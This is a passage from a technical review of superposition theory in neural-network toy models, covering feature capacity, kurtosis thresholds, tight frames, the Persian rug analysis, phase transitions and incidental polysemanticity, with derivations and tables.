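Minimising the loss $L$ over everything else about $W$ leaves a function of the capacities alone. The remaining problem is to minimise $L$ with each $C_i$ between 0 and 1 and their sum at most $m$. Scherlis and colleagues assumed that extra capacity never raises the loss, and that for every permitted division of the budget there is a matrix $W$ that produces it.

The marginal benefit of feature $i$ is $-\partial L/\partial C_i$, the reduction in loss per unit of extra capacity. Suppose two features both have fractional capacities and one has the higher marginal benefit. Moving a little capacity to it from the other would lower the loss, so the division was not optimal. At the optimum, then, there is a single threshold $\lambda$, and every feature falls into one of three groups:

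- Ignored features have $C_i=0$, and their marginal benefit is at most $\lambda$ even for the first sliver of capacity.
- Shared features have $0<C_i<1$, and their marginal benefit is exactly $\lambda$.
- Dedicated features have $C_i=1$, and their marginal benefit is at least $\lambda$ even for the last sliver.

Economists use the same rule to allocate any scarce good. The rule explains why so many features in the 2022 experiments had a capacity of exactly 0 or 1, and it holds for any other definition of capacity that satisfies the two assumptions. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) misreports the rule as a claim that features share dimensions only when more capacity would no longer reduce the loss. That would describe a layer with spare capacity. In a full layer, more capacity would normally help every feature that shares dimensions, and by the same amount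 per unit.

Equal marginal benefits are necessary for features to share dimensions, but not sufficient. If two identical features each have capacity $\tfrac12$ and returns are increasing, each additional unit of capacity helps a feature more than the last. Any small transfer then raises the recipient's marginal benefit and lowers the donor's, so further transfers keep reducing the loss until one feature has a whole dimension and the other has nothing. Features share dimensions at a stable optimum only if returns diminish, which depends on the loss.

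### Adding up squares

Scherlis and colleagues therefore needed a model whose marginal benefits they could calculate. They chose a network with one layer of $m$ neurons, each of which squares its input. The network adds up the squares and a bias $b$, and its target is a weighted sum of the squared features:

$$y=\sum_i v_ix_i^2,\qquad \tilde y=\|Wx\|^2+b.$$

The positive coefficient $v_i$ acts as the importance of feature $i$. With $n$ neurons, the network could give each feature its own neuron and compute $y$ exactly, but with $m<n$ it has to approximate. Unlike the 2022 toy model, this network outputs a single number rather than reconstructing its input, so the model concerns computation with shared neurons.

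The features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and the same fourth moment $\kappa=\mathbb E[x_i^4]$. For such features $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variance comes from rare large values. It is 3 for a Gaussian distribution. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

$$(\kappa-1)\sum_i\big(\|w_i\|^2-v_i\big)^2+2\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2.$$

The first sum is the error in the weights on the squares $x_i^2$. The second comes from products $x_ix_j$, which appear in the network's output whenever two directions overlap but are absent from the target. Scherlis and colleagues call these "hallucinated correlations".

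The number 3 has a special role because both sums then have the same coefficient, 2. The loss becomes twice the squared distance, entry by entry, between $W^\top W$ and the diagonal matrix of importances. Since $W^\top W$ has rank at most $m$, the best it can do is copy the $m$ largest diagonal entries and leave the rest at zero. When $\kappa$ is above 3, an error on the diagonal costs more than an equal error off it, and it can pay to accept some interference in exchange for representing more features. (The linear network of the previous section had equal coefficients whatever the sparsity, which is why overlapping three equally important features there only tied with dropping one.)

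Capacity makes this precise. Let $\ell_i=\|w_i\|^2$. The interference involving feature $i$ is $\ell_i^2/C_i-\ell_i^2$, so the loss splits into separate terms, one per feature, and each depends only on that feature's length and capacity. With the best length for a given capacity, the term for feature $i$ is

$$\frac{2(\kappa-1)(1-C_i)\,v_i^2}{2+(\kappa-3)C_i}.$$

Feature $i$'s contribution to the loss falls from $(\kappa-1)v_i^2$ at zero capacity to 0 at full capacity. It falls in a straight line when $\kappa=3$. When $\kappa$ is above 3, the curve flattens as it descends, so returns diminish and features may share dimensions. When $\kappa$ is below 3, the curve steepens, so each of the $m$ most important features gets its own dimension and the others get no capacity.

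In this model, sharing depends on kurtosis, and sparsity is one way to raise it. If a feature is nonzero with probability $p$, and its nonzero values have mean 0 and kurtosis $\kappa_0$, then its overall kurtosis is $\kappa=\kappa_0/p$. Nonzero values spread uniformly between $-a$ and $a$ give $\kappa=9/(5p)$, which exceeds 3 when $p<0.6$. If the nonzero values are always $+a$ or $-a$, $\kappa$ exceeds 3 when $p<\tfrac13$. With Gaussian values it exceeds 3 at any $p$ below 1, and with heavier-tailed values it does so even without sparsity.

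### Four features, two dimensions

Setting all the marginal benefits of the shared features equal gives their capacities:

$$C_i=\frac{(\kappa-1)v_i/\tau-2}{\kappa-3},\qquad \ell_i=\tau C_i,$$

where $\tau$ is whatever number makes the total come to $m$. Features with $v_i\ge\tau$ get a whole dimension, and those with $v_i\le 2\tau/(\kappa-1)$ get none.

For example, with uniform features at $p=0.2$ (so $\kappa=9$), importances of 6, 3, 2 and $\tfrac12$, and a layer with $m=2$, the solution has $\tau=4$.

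| Importance | Capacity | Marginal benefit | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 72 | 0 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 32 | 8 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 32 | 10.7 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

The most important feature has a dimension of its own. The next two lie along one line perpendicular to it, with squared lengths $\tfrac83$ and $\tfrac43$, so they split the second dimension two to one. Their marginal benefits are equal, and those of the other two features are on the correct sides of 32. The total loss is 20.7, compared with 34 if the top two features each had a dimension and the rest were dropped.

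The result reverses when features are dense. At $p=0.9$, where the kurtosis is 2, the same split of capacity gives a loss of 7.95, while keeping only the top two features gives 4.25.

The formulas also give a complete phase diagram, including the boundaries for uniform feature values. Scherlis and colleagues used six features in three dimensions, varying the importance $V$ of one feature and keeping the importance of the others at 1.

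| $p$ | $\kappa$ | Ignored if $V$ is below | Dedicated if $V$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.36 | 1.82 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.018 | 2.46 |

As features get rarer, the lower boundary falls towards zero, so almost any feature gets some capacity. The upper boundary never rises above $(n-1)/(m-1)$, which is 2.5 here, so a feature whose importance exceeds this limit has its own dimension at any sparsity.

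When $\kappa$ is at most 3, the feature switches directly from ignored to dedicated as $V$ passes 1, whereas above 3 its capacity rises continuously from 0 to 1 as $V$ increases. This complicates the 2022 claim that a sharp phase change governs superposition. The quadratic model has a region without sharing, as Elhage and colleagues hoped real networks might, but where features share dimensions, capacity changes continuously with importance. Scherlis and colleagues compare the diagram to a physical system in which a line of abrupt transitions ends at a critical point. They call the analogy loose, and it is unclear whether anything corresponds to the critical exponents that physicists measure.

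They then trained networks on both tasks with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU (a smoothed ReLU) activations. On their own task, all three gave the same general diagram, with an abrupt switch for mildly sparse features and a gradual one for very sparse features. The compression task gave a large region where capacity stayed near $\tfrac12$, presumably because of antipodal pairs. With six features in three dimensions, some features also shared dimensions even when they were orders of magnitude more important than the others. The squaring network therefore reproduces the three outcomes of the 2022 experiments, but the boundaries between them differ.

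### Blocks

A matrix is efficient if its capacities add up to exactly $m$. Scherlis and colleagues worked out every form such a matrix can take, and most of their argument already appears in the proof of the bound.

Equality requires the column $g_i$ of each represented feature to be a multiple of $Pe_i$, say $g_i=a_iPe_i$. Since $G$ and $P$ are symmetric, $a_iP_{ij}=G_{ij}=G_{ji}=a_jP_{ij}$. If $a_i\ne a_j$, then $P_{ij}=0$ and therefore $w_i\cdot w_j=G_{ij}=0$. The represented features therefore split into blocks, each with a single value $a$. The blocks occupy perpendicular subspaces, and the directions within each block form a tight frame, with $WW^\top=aI$ on the block's subspace. Conversely, every matrix with this structure is efficient.

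Inside a block, a feature's capacity is $C_i=\ell_i/a$. Features with less capacity have shorter vectors, which lie closer together so that the whole arrangement stays balanced. If a feature's capacity reaches 1, its vector becomes perpendicular to all the others and the feature forms its own block.

A single large block can divide a total capacity of $m$ among features in any proportion, as long as each feature's capacity is between 0 and 1. Scherlis and colleagues proved that a tight frame exists for every such division, which also establishes the second assumption behind their allocation rule. But the block has only one scale factor, so the capacities fix the relative lengths of the directions. Many small blocks can each have their own scale, but the capacities within each block must add up to a whole number.

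In the quadratic model the best lengths are $\ell_i=\tau C_i$, with the same $\tau$ for every shared feature. One large block satisfies this automatically, and the trained networks had one large block plus any ignored or dedicated features. It is perhaps too strong to say that the model favours a large block, however, because the loss depends only on lengths and capacities. Six equally important features in three dimensions have the same loss whether they form three collinear pairs or spread evenly through the space. When importances are unequal, the capacities of a small group of features rarely add up to a whole number, and without a whole-number total the group can't form a block. The compression network's small polytopes must come from something else in its loss. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that the lengths a large block imposes are a poor fit for that loss, but they don't derive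 this.

Jermyn (2022), a co-author of the capacity paper, analyzed the question in terms of interference in *Toy Models and Tegum Products*. In geometry, a tegum product combines shapes placed in perpendicular subspaces. Jermyn assumed that each pair of directions at angle $\theta$ adds a loss proportional to $|\cos\theta|^r$. Splitting the space into subspaces makes most pairs perpendicular but increases the overlaps among the remaining pairs. Many small subspaces are best when $r$ is small, because the number of overlapping pairs matters most, while one large space is best when $r$ is large, because the largest overlaps dominate. For 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions, Jermyn found the changeover slightly above $r=2$. The quadratic model uses squared inner products, so it has $r=2$, which fits with the finding that block size makes little difference in that model.

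He applied the same reasoning to the ReLU model. When features are very sparse, the negative biases remove small overlaps, so only large ones matter and the subspaces should grow. When features are dense, the average overlap matters, so the subspaces should shrink. The subspaces changed in the same way in the 2022 experiments.

The argument is a heuristic. It uses a bound on how well directions can spread out in place of the actual arrangements, and it ignores the sign of each overlap, which strongly affects a ReLU's output. Jermyn's first formula also predicted more subspaces for larger $r$, the reverse of his conclusion. A reader, Aryan Bhatt, noticed this, and Jermyn replaced the formula with a numerical calculation. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda raised a deeper objection, that perpendicular pairs don't require separate subspaces. Eight directions spaced evenly around a plane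 include many perpendicular pairs, but they can't be sorted into perpendicular groups. Jermyn agreed. He could show that a partition often gives more perpendicular pairs than one alternative of this kind, but not that it gives more than every such alternative.

Block size affects how easily a network can be understood neuron by neuron. If the blocks are small, some choice of axes makes each neuron respond to only a few features, whereas neurons in one large block mix many features whatever the axes. Scherlis and colleagues therefore hoped that changing a network's architecture might control how polysemantic it becomes.

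### Uses and limits of the measure

Capacity describes only how the directions are arranged. Shi and colleagues stress that it specifies no decoder, accuracy or causal role for a feature, and that it isn't Shannon's capacity, the amount of information a channel can carry. Two features have capacity $\tfrac12$ each whether they point in opposite directions or the same direction, because the definition squares the inner products. If the features are rare and take only the values 0 and 1, a ReLU decoder recovers the opposite pair almost perfectly, but for the aligned pair, $h=1$ could mean either feature, and no decoder can determine which.

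The kurtosis threshold also does not apply outside the quadratic model. The previous section's example of two on/off features sharing one dimension with a ReLU is a counterexample. At $p=0.4$ their kurtosis is only about 1.2, yet representing them as an opposite pair still gives a lower loss than dropping one (0.22 against 0.24). The allocation rule is more general, but applying it to a trained language model would require knowing the features and how the loss changes with each one's capacity, and neither is known in advance.

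The later literature took up the measure more than the model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), on the features of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, cites the capacity account as one of the advances in the theory of superposition, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues list it among the works that connect superposition with tight frames. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, rewrote the formula as

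$$C_i=\frac{\|w_i\|^2}{\hat w_i^\top WW^\top\hat w_i}.$$

The denominator is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of $WW^\top$, with weights given by how much of $w_i$ lies in each eigenspace. Those weights can't be recovered from a single capacity value, so Ivanov and colleagues record them separately for each feature. They use them to argue, as part of the later work on solving the ReLU toy model, that full use of capacity forces tight frames in that model too. Other researchers have since measured capacity in trained networks, where how well it predicts is an empirical question.

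## 2023 to 2026: solving the toy model

Scherlis and colleagues could solve their squaring network because its loss depends only on lengths and capacities. The ReLU network of the 2022 report is harder to solve because how much one feature disturbs another depends on the sign of their overlap, on the bias, and on which other features are active. Everyone who has since tried to derive its behaviour has had to simplify it, usually by keeping the network tiny or by making it so large that only averages matter. These simplifications sometimes make their results look contradictory.

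### Two features, exactly

Tom McGrath gave the earliest derivation in his comment on the report by Elhage and colleagues, where he derived the exact loss for $n=2$ and $m=1$ without biases. He split each feature's distribution into a spike at zero and a uniform part, then replaced the ReLU with an integral over only the inputs that make its argument positive.

With equal importances the result is simple enough to work out by hand. If the two weights have opposite signs and the same squared length $\ell$, the expected loss is

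$$\tfrac23p(1-p)(1-\ell)^2+p^2\left(\tfrac23-\tfrac{\ell}{2}+\tfrac{\ell^2}{6}\right),$$

which is smallest at $\ell=(8-5p)/(8-6p)$. This is 1 for very rare features and 1.1 at $p=\tfrac12$. The theoretical phase diagram of 2022 held the length at 1, whereas the best weights in fact drift as the sparsity changes.

If the weights have the same sign, the ReLU's input is never negative, so the ReLU has no effect and the network is linear. Its best weights are both $1/\sqrt2$, and each output is the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$. McGrath called this solution, which is missing from the 2022 diagram, the "confused feature" regime. Its loss is $p/3-p^2/4$, which drops below that of the opposite pair at about $p=0.58$, where the best weights jump.

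But the confused solution beats dropping a feature only because the biases are missing. Without a bias, dropping feature 2 gives a loss of $p/3$. With one, the network can output the feature's mean, which lowers the loss to the same $p/3-p^2/4$. So in the full toy model, with equal importances, aligning two features has the same loss as dropping one.

McGrath also noticed that, near a transition, the lower of the two minima on the loss surface sometimes has a much smaller basin of attraction, so training may settle in the worse arrangement. The next group to analyze the model exactly found a clear case of this.

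### Polygons in the plane

Chen and colleagues simplified the inputs. In their version exactly one feature is active at a time, chosen at random, with a value uniform between 0 and 1. This is the limit of very rare features in a network of fixed size. Two active features never meet, so the integrals have a closed form. Write $\ell_i$ for the squared length of $w_i$ and $g_{ij}$ for $w_i\cdot w_j$. A represented feature with a bias $b_i\le0$ then contributes

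$$(1-\ell_i)^2-3(1-\ell_i)b_i+3b_i^2+b_i^3\left(\frac1{\ell_i}+\frac1{\ell_i^2}\right)+\sum_{j\ne i,\;g_{ij}>-b_i}\frac{(g_{ij}+b_i)^3}{g_{ij}}$$

to $3n$ times the loss. The terms before the sum are the error in reading feature $i$ when it is active. The sum is the interference when another feature is active, and it includes only overlaps large enough to get past the negative bias. A feature with no direction and no positive bias contributes 1.

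Chen and colleagues then looked for critical points, where training can stall. For $m=2$, they proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, with any remaining features left out. For larger $n$, they conjecture that a polygon using all $n$ features is a critical point if and only if $n$ is a multiple of 4.

Most of their experiments used six features in the plane. A square stores four of them perfectly and drops two, for a loss of 0.111. The polygons with more corners do better:

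| Arrangement | Length | Bias | Loss | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth feature dropped | 1.17 | −0.28 | 0.069 | 7 |
| Pentagon, sixth output set to its mean | 1.17 | −0.28 | 0.062 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 1.32 | −0.62 | 0.048 | 8.5 |

The hexagon has the lowest loss, though it reproduces features rather crudely. Neighbouring directions have an inner product of 0.87, so the network needs a large negative bias to suppress interference, and long directions to make up for the bias. A feature with value $t$ comes out as $1.74t-0.62$, or as zero if $t$ is below about 0.35.

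The last column comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. The local learning coefficient measures how quickly the set of parameters with nearly the same loss shrinks as the tolerance is tightened. A low coefficient means the solution sits in a large flat region. For the solutions in the table, it equals half the number of independent directions in parameter space that raise the loss. The network has 18 parameters, 12 in $W$ and 6 biases. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions and a coefficient of 8.5. In the first pentagon, the dropped feature's two weights and bias can also vary without changing the loss, as long as its output stays at zero. This removes three more directions and leaves a coefficient of 7.

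The coefficient matters most clearly for Bayesian learning, which weighs all possible parameters by how well they fit $N$ training examples. A region of parameters gets most of the weight if it minimises, roughly,

$$N\times\text{loss}+\lambda\log N+\text{constant},$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient and the loss is on the log-likelihood scale. With few examples the flat pentagon region should win, and with many the lower loss of the hexagon should. Chen and colleagues calculated that the switch should happen near $N=600$. When they sampled from the Bayesian posterior, it happened between 600 and 700. The formula is only exact for large $N$, and below 400 their method of classifying the samples became unreliable, so this one transition is the real test.

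The researchers also trained the model by gradient descent, starting some runs near a square and 400 others from scattered samples of the posterior. The loss curves had long plateaus separated by sudden drops, and the plateaus matched the losses of critical points the researchers had already classified. Some runs ended at a square, in some cases with a large negative bias shutting off one or two of its outputs. Others went on to a pentagon. The estimated learning coefficient rose at each drop in the loss.

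No training run moved from a pentagon to a hexagon, even though the hexagon has a lower loss and Bayesian learning makes that move. Chen and colleagues suggest that the move may be possible but unlikely at each training step. They therefore propose that whenever training jumps between two arrangements, the Bayesian posterior also switches between them at some sample size, but that the reverse need not hold. Their calculations supported this for most of the jumps they saw and were inconclusive for two.

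This explains much of what Elhage and colleagues had seen in small networks. Loss curves fall in steps because training stalls near one polygon and then moves to the next. The researchers needed repeated training runs to get clean pictures because a run can get stuck at the wrong shape. However, the proofs cover only two dimensions and one active feature at a time, while a large network at realistic sparsity has many dimensions and several features active at once.

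### The Persian rug

Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, went to the opposite extreme. They let the number of features grow very large, keeping $p$ and the ratio $m/n$ fixed, so that $np$ grows too and many features are active on every input. They also gave the decoder its own weights. The output is

$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(Mx+b),\qquad M=W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}},$$

where $M$ is an $n\times n$ matrix of rank at most $m$. In the original toy model, $M$ would be the Gram matrix $W^\top W$. All features were equally important and equally frequent.

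The trained networks had little visible structure. In one with $n=512$ and $p=0.045$, the diagonal entries of $M$ were all $1.29\pm0.01$, the biases were all $-0.18\pm0.01$, and the off-diagonal entries resembled noise around zero. Cowsik and colleagues trained networks over a range of $p$ and $m/n$, and found that the diagonal entries and biases varied less between features as $n$ increased, up to 8192 in the largest runs. They also found that in large networks no row of $M$ was dominated by a few large entries. The interference on any one output is therefore a sum of many small contributions, so its distribution is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem.

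This turns a problem with millions of weights into one with three numbers. Output $i$ is

$$x'_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\gamma(x_i+\nu_i)+b\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the common diagonal entry and $\nu_i$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. (Any mean of the noise can go into the bias.) The exact entries of $M$ matter only through $\sigma$. The values in the 512-feature network show how the decoder works: a feature at 0.5 comes out at about 0.47 on average, and an inactive feature stays at zero unless the interference is fairly large.

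Training can choose $\gamma$ and $b$ freely, but not $\sigma$. Rescale $M$ so that its diagonal entries are 1. Its trace is then $n$ and its rank at most $m$, so by the same argument as for the Welch bound, its squared entries sum to at least $n^2/m$. Subtracting the diagonal leaves at least $n/m-1$ per row on average. Multiplying by the variance of one feature gives

$$\sigma^2\ \ge\ \left(\frac p3-\frac{p^2}4\right)\left(\frac nm-1\right).$$

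At $p=0.05$ with four features per dimension, the noise has a standard deviation of at least 0.22, for features with values from 0 to 1.

Equality requires $M$ to be symmetric with $m$ equal nonzero eigenvalues. Such an $M$ is the Gram matrix of a tight frame, here with directions of equal length, and the best decoder is again the transpose of the encoder. Reusing $W$ therefore does not make the 2022 toy model any worse in this regime.

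To show that nothing else about the weights matters, Cowsik and colleagues built a set by hand. They took a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of $+1$s and $-1$s with perpendicular columns, and kept $m$ of its $n$ columns. Scaled by $1/\sqrt m$, the rows are $n$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions and form a tight frame. The resulting $M$ has a repeating pattern, like a Persian rug, that doesn't appear in trained weights. But after they tuned $\gamma$ and $b$, the hand-built model's loss practically matched that of the trained networks.

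So in this limit, features don't form small polytopes. Each feature overlaps slightly with many others and has capacity $m/n$, with no preferred fractions.

The three-number description also gives the loss at high sparsity. When $m/n$ is far below $p$, the loss per feature is about $p/3$, the same as if the network had stored nothing. When $m/n$ is far above $p$, the loss is of order $p^2n/m$, up to logarithmic factors. So the network starts to work well once its width clearly exceeds $np$, the average number of active features.

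A better activation function wouldn't help much. The interference distorts the value of an active feature, and neither a function applied separately to each output nor a rule that keeps only some of the outputs can remove the distortion. Basis pursuit can recover the same features exactly because it solves for all of them together.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues fairly describe the analysis as heuristic, since the symmetry between features and the Gaussian interference have been observed in trained networks, but nobody has proved that training produces them. The solution is also optimal only among arrangements with Gaussian interference. When $n=2m$, the features can instead be arranged in opposite pairs. This is also a tight frame and meets the bound on $\sigma$ exactly, but each feature interferes with only one other. The loss per feature is then $p^2/6$, whereas Gaussian noise with the same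 variance gives a loss of at least about $p^2/3$ when $p$ is small. If large networks spread their interference evenly even at this ratio, as the measurements suggest, they miss a better solution.

### What full capacity implies

Ivanov and colleagues assumed that the network uses all its capacity, so that the capacities add up to $m$, and asked what this implies about the directions. They made no assumption about the number of active features.

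Their main tool is the frame operator $F=WW^\top$, an $m\times m$ matrix. Relabelling the features scrambles the entries of the Gram matrix but leaves $F$ unchanged. Their example is the triangular bipyramid from the 2022 report, with "rock", "paper" and "scissors" as the triangle and "heads" and "tails" at the poles. It gives

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac32&0&0\\0&\tfrac32&0\\0&0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

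An eigenspace of $F$ is a set of directions that $F$ stretches by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. Here the plane is one eigenspace, with eigenvalue $\tfrac32$, and the axis is the other, with eigenvalue 2. Each feature lies in one of them, and its capacity is its squared length divided by that eigenspace's eigenvalue, which gives $\tfrac23$ for each feature in the triangle and $\tfrac12$ for each feature in the pair.

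The central theorem is that full capacity always has this consequence: each feature lies in a single eigenspace. To see why, suppose feature $i$ has a share $q_e$ of its squared length in the eigenspace with eigenvalue $a_e$. Then

$$C_i=\frac{\|w_i\|^2}{\sum_e q_ea_e}\ \le\ \|w_i\|^2\sum_e\frac{q_e}{a_e},$$

because the average of some positive numbers times the average of their reciprocals is never less than 1. The right-hand side is the alternative capacity from Scherlis and colleagues' appendix, which always sums to the rank of $W$. (Fred Zhang, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had pointed out the connection in another comment on the 2022 report, using the standard name for this quantity, the leverage score.) If the capacities also add up to the rank, every one of these inequalities must be an equality, and that happens only when each feature's length belongs to one eigenvalue. A second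 theorem follows, that the features in each eigenspace form a tight frame there.

This is very nearly the block structure that Scherlis and colleagues had derived in October 2022. The new part is mostly the evidence that trained networks come close to it. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 networks with $n=1024$, widths from 16 to 512, and $p$ from 1 down to 0.01. The capacities added up to nearly $m$ throughout, with a little slack at high sparsity, where a few features were spread over many eigenspaces.

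Nearly full capacity in a narrow layer is weak evidence that each feature lies in a single eigenspace, because random vectors achieve it too. Random unit vectors have an average squared inner product of $1/m$, so their capacities add up to about $nm/(n+m-1)$. With $n=1024$ and $m=16$, this is 98.6 per cent of the maximum, even though the frame operator typically has 16 different eigenvalues and each random vector has some component in every eigenspace. At $m=512$, random vectors would reach only two thirds of the maximum, so nearly full capacity there is much stronger evidence about the effect of training.

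The theorems also don't determine the shapes. Six equally long directions in a plane can form a hexagon, or two triangles turned at any angle to one another, and each arrangement is a tight frame. With $n=2m$, a set of perpendicular opposite pairs, the simplest of the 2022 shapes, has exactly the same frame operator as a Persian rug of the same lengths, even though the rug contains no small shapes. Ivanov and colleagues go further and classify symmetric arrangements by the eigenspaces of their Gram matrices. For instance, if $k+1$ equally long directions in $k$ dimensions form a tight frame and add up to zero, they must form a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in higher dimensions). But this method identifies a shape that is already there and doesn't predict which one a network will learn at a given sparsity. The suggested reason why the shapes persist during training is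 a hypothesis.

### Partial and full representation

Cowsik and colleagues had assumed, based on their own runs, that a large network treats identical features alike. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, found that this assumption fails in narrow layers. They went back to the original toy model, with a shared $W$ and equal importances, and trained it with $n=10{,}000$ features whose active values were uniform between 0 and 2. They varied the width $m$, the average number of active features $np$, and how unequal the features' frequencies were.

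With equal frequencies and $np=50$, a narrow network gave one group of features directions of roughly equal length and the rest directions of almost no length. The features were statistically identical, so nothing about a feature determined which group it was in. Guo and colleagues call this partial representation. As they widened the network, the represented group grew to include every feature, which they call full representation.

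To count the represented features they used

$$n_{\text{rep}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\|w_i\|^2\right)^2}{\sum_i\|w_i\|^4},$$

which equals the size of the group if its members are equally long and the rest are zero. It was always larger than $m$, so even the narrowest networks had overlapping directions. The fraction $n_{\text{rep}}/n$ rose to 1 without a jump, which makes the transition continuous in the physicist's sense.

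Why would a network drop some of its identical features? Dropping a feature costs a fixed amount, roughly its variance. Storing one costs whatever error the interference causes, but it also adds interference to every other stored feature. The network balances the two. Guo and colleagues calculated the balance by assuming that the stored features have equal lengths and receive Gaussian interference, with the smallest average overlap that the Welch argument allows. The total loss is

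$$n_{\text{rep}}L_{\text{stored}}+(n-n_{\text{rep}})L_{\text{dropped}},$$

where $L_{\text{stored}}$ grows with $n_{\text{rep}}$. If the best $n_{\text{rep}}$ is less than $n$, it doesn't depend on $n$ at all, because dropped features add no interference. This accounts for an observation of Elhage and colleagues, that the number of features a network learns hardly depends on how many are available, as long as there are far more of them than dimensions.

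The critical width, where the last features get their directions, grows as

$$m^*\ \sim\ np\log(1/p),$$

the same combination as in the compressed-sensing bound. For $n=10{,}000$ and $np=50$ it is about 265, up to a constant that depends on how much the active values vary. The loss behaves differently on the two sides. Well below $m^*$, the loss per feature is about $\tfrac43p$ and hardly depends on the width. Well above it, the loss is about $\tfrac23p^2(n/m)\log(1/p)$, which agrees with Cowsik and colleagues' scaling and falls as $1/m$. (The later literature on scaling laws is largely about that $1/m$.) The trained networks followed these trends, with a slightly lower loss than predicted under full representation. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to finite size, and they note that a Gaussian ignores the fine structure of the directions and overestimates how much interference gets past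 the ReLU.

They then made the frequencies unequal, with $p_i$ proportional to $i^{-\epsilon}$ for small exponents such as $\epsilon=0.2$. The rarest features got their directions last, the critical width rose, and the loss fell. Their approximation had predicted that the loss wouldn't change in a wide network, because it assumed that every stored feature takes up the same amount of space. But in the trained networks, frequent features took up more space and received less interference. A corrected calculation reproduces this, but only accurately when the frequencies are nearly equal.

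These results are in some tension with *The Persian Rug*, where differences between features faded everywhere as $n$ grew. Guo and colleagues' split appears when $m$ is only a few per cent of $n$, and their decoder reuses the encoder's weights. Either difference in setup might explain the disagreement, but neither paper tests this.

### Where jumps and polytopes survive

Shi and colleagues warn that seemingly conflicting results about superposition often assume different decoders or different distributions of feature values. The analyses of the toy model also differ in how many features are active at once.

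| Analysis | Active features | Size | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath | 0, 1 or 2 | $n=2$, $m=1$, no bias | opposite or aligned |
| Chen and colleagues | exactly 1 | polygons proved for $m=2$ | regular polygons |
| Cowsik and colleagues | very many | $n\to\infty$, $m/n$ fixed | even spread, all stored |
| Ivanov and colleagues | any number | any, at full capacity | tight frames |
| Guo and colleagues | many, but far fewer than $n$ | $n=10{,}000$ | even spread, some or all stored |

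Elhage and colleagues used "phase change" for several things, and later work supports some of these uses better than others. Sudden drops in the loss during training are well supported in models with two hidden dimensions, where the plateaus match known critical points. The jump between arrangements as sparsity changes still occurs in very small networks, though McGrath showed that the best weights also move smoothly between jumps. In large networks, the number of stored features grows continuously with width. Each feature still ends up either stored or dropped, with little in between, so a single feature might well change sharply even though the network as a whole does not.

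Networks with equally important, independent features now seem unlikely to avoid superposition unless the features are dense. This weakens the hope that some networks would fall on the side of the sharp boundary with no superposition. Guo and colleagues consider a network that stores $m$ perpendicular features and drops the rest. Adding one more feature, opposite to one already stored, lowers the loss by an amount of order $p$ and raises it by an amount of order $p^2$. When feature values are uniformly distributed starting at zero, the net effect is a lower loss whenever $p<\tfrac47$, for any $n$ and $m$ with $n>m$. The threshold is the same for two features in one dimension when both lengths are fixed at 1.

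Regular polygons are well supported when there are two dimensions and features almost never occur together. Tight frames have the widest support, since they appear in the Persian rug solution and follow from full capacity in general. Small polytopes in large spaces have the least support. No one has derived the best-known picture of 2022, in which capacities cluster at fractions such as $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac25$ in networks with $n=400$ and $m=30$. Over much of its range, such a network has many active features on a typical input, so the one-feature analysis doesn't apply to it as a whole. The Gaussian analysis doesn't apply either, because each feature interferes with only a few others. Chen and colleagues' formula may well describe a single pentagon inside such a network, where two of the five features are seldom active together, but it can't explain why the space divides into pentagons.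 The only explanation so far is Jermyn's heuristic argument about overlaps.

All four later papers also give every feature the same importance in their main analysis. The 2022 phase diagrams had importance on one axis, and McGrath's two-feature calculation is the only one of these derivations that covers varying importance for the ReLU network.

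## 2023 and 2024: polysemantic neurons in networks with room to spare

In the models discussed so far, features shared neurons or dimensions because there were too few for each feature to have its own. But polysemantic neurons alone don't show that a network is too narrow, because polysemanticity has other causes, as Scherlis and colleagues noted in October 2022. A month later, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguished superposition from polysemanticity and described superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons.

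The main challenge came from Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues' *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024). They showed that a network with at least one neuron per feature can still end up with neurons that respond to several features, solely because of its random starting weights. They called this incidental polysemanticity.

### How two features end up on one neuron

*Incidental polysemanticity*, the preliminary report of this work, uses a model close to the 2022 toy model. The model has $n$ features, $m\ge n$ hidden neurons and no biases, and its output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx)$. Each training input has exactly one active feature, with value 1. The hidden layer has no ReLU, so a neuron's activation can be negative.

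The main addition is L1 regularisation, a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. When only feature $i$ is active the hidden vector is $w_i$, so the total loss is

$$\sum_i\Big[(1-\|w_i\|^2)^2+\sum_{j\ne i}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2+\lambda\|w_i\|_1\Big].$$

The first two terms are the usual benefit of representing a feature and loss from interference. The third depends on the choice of axes. A direction of length 1 has an L1 norm of 1 if it lies along a single neuron and $\sqrt m$ if it spreads evenly over all $m$ neurons. The penalty therefore pushes each feature towards one neuron.

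The starting weights largely decide which neuron that is. They are random, with a typical size of about $1/\sqrt m$. If we ignore interference for a moment, gradient descent changes the size of feature $i$'s weight on neuron $a$ at the rate

$$4(1-\|w_i\|^2)\,|w_{ia}|-\lambda.$$

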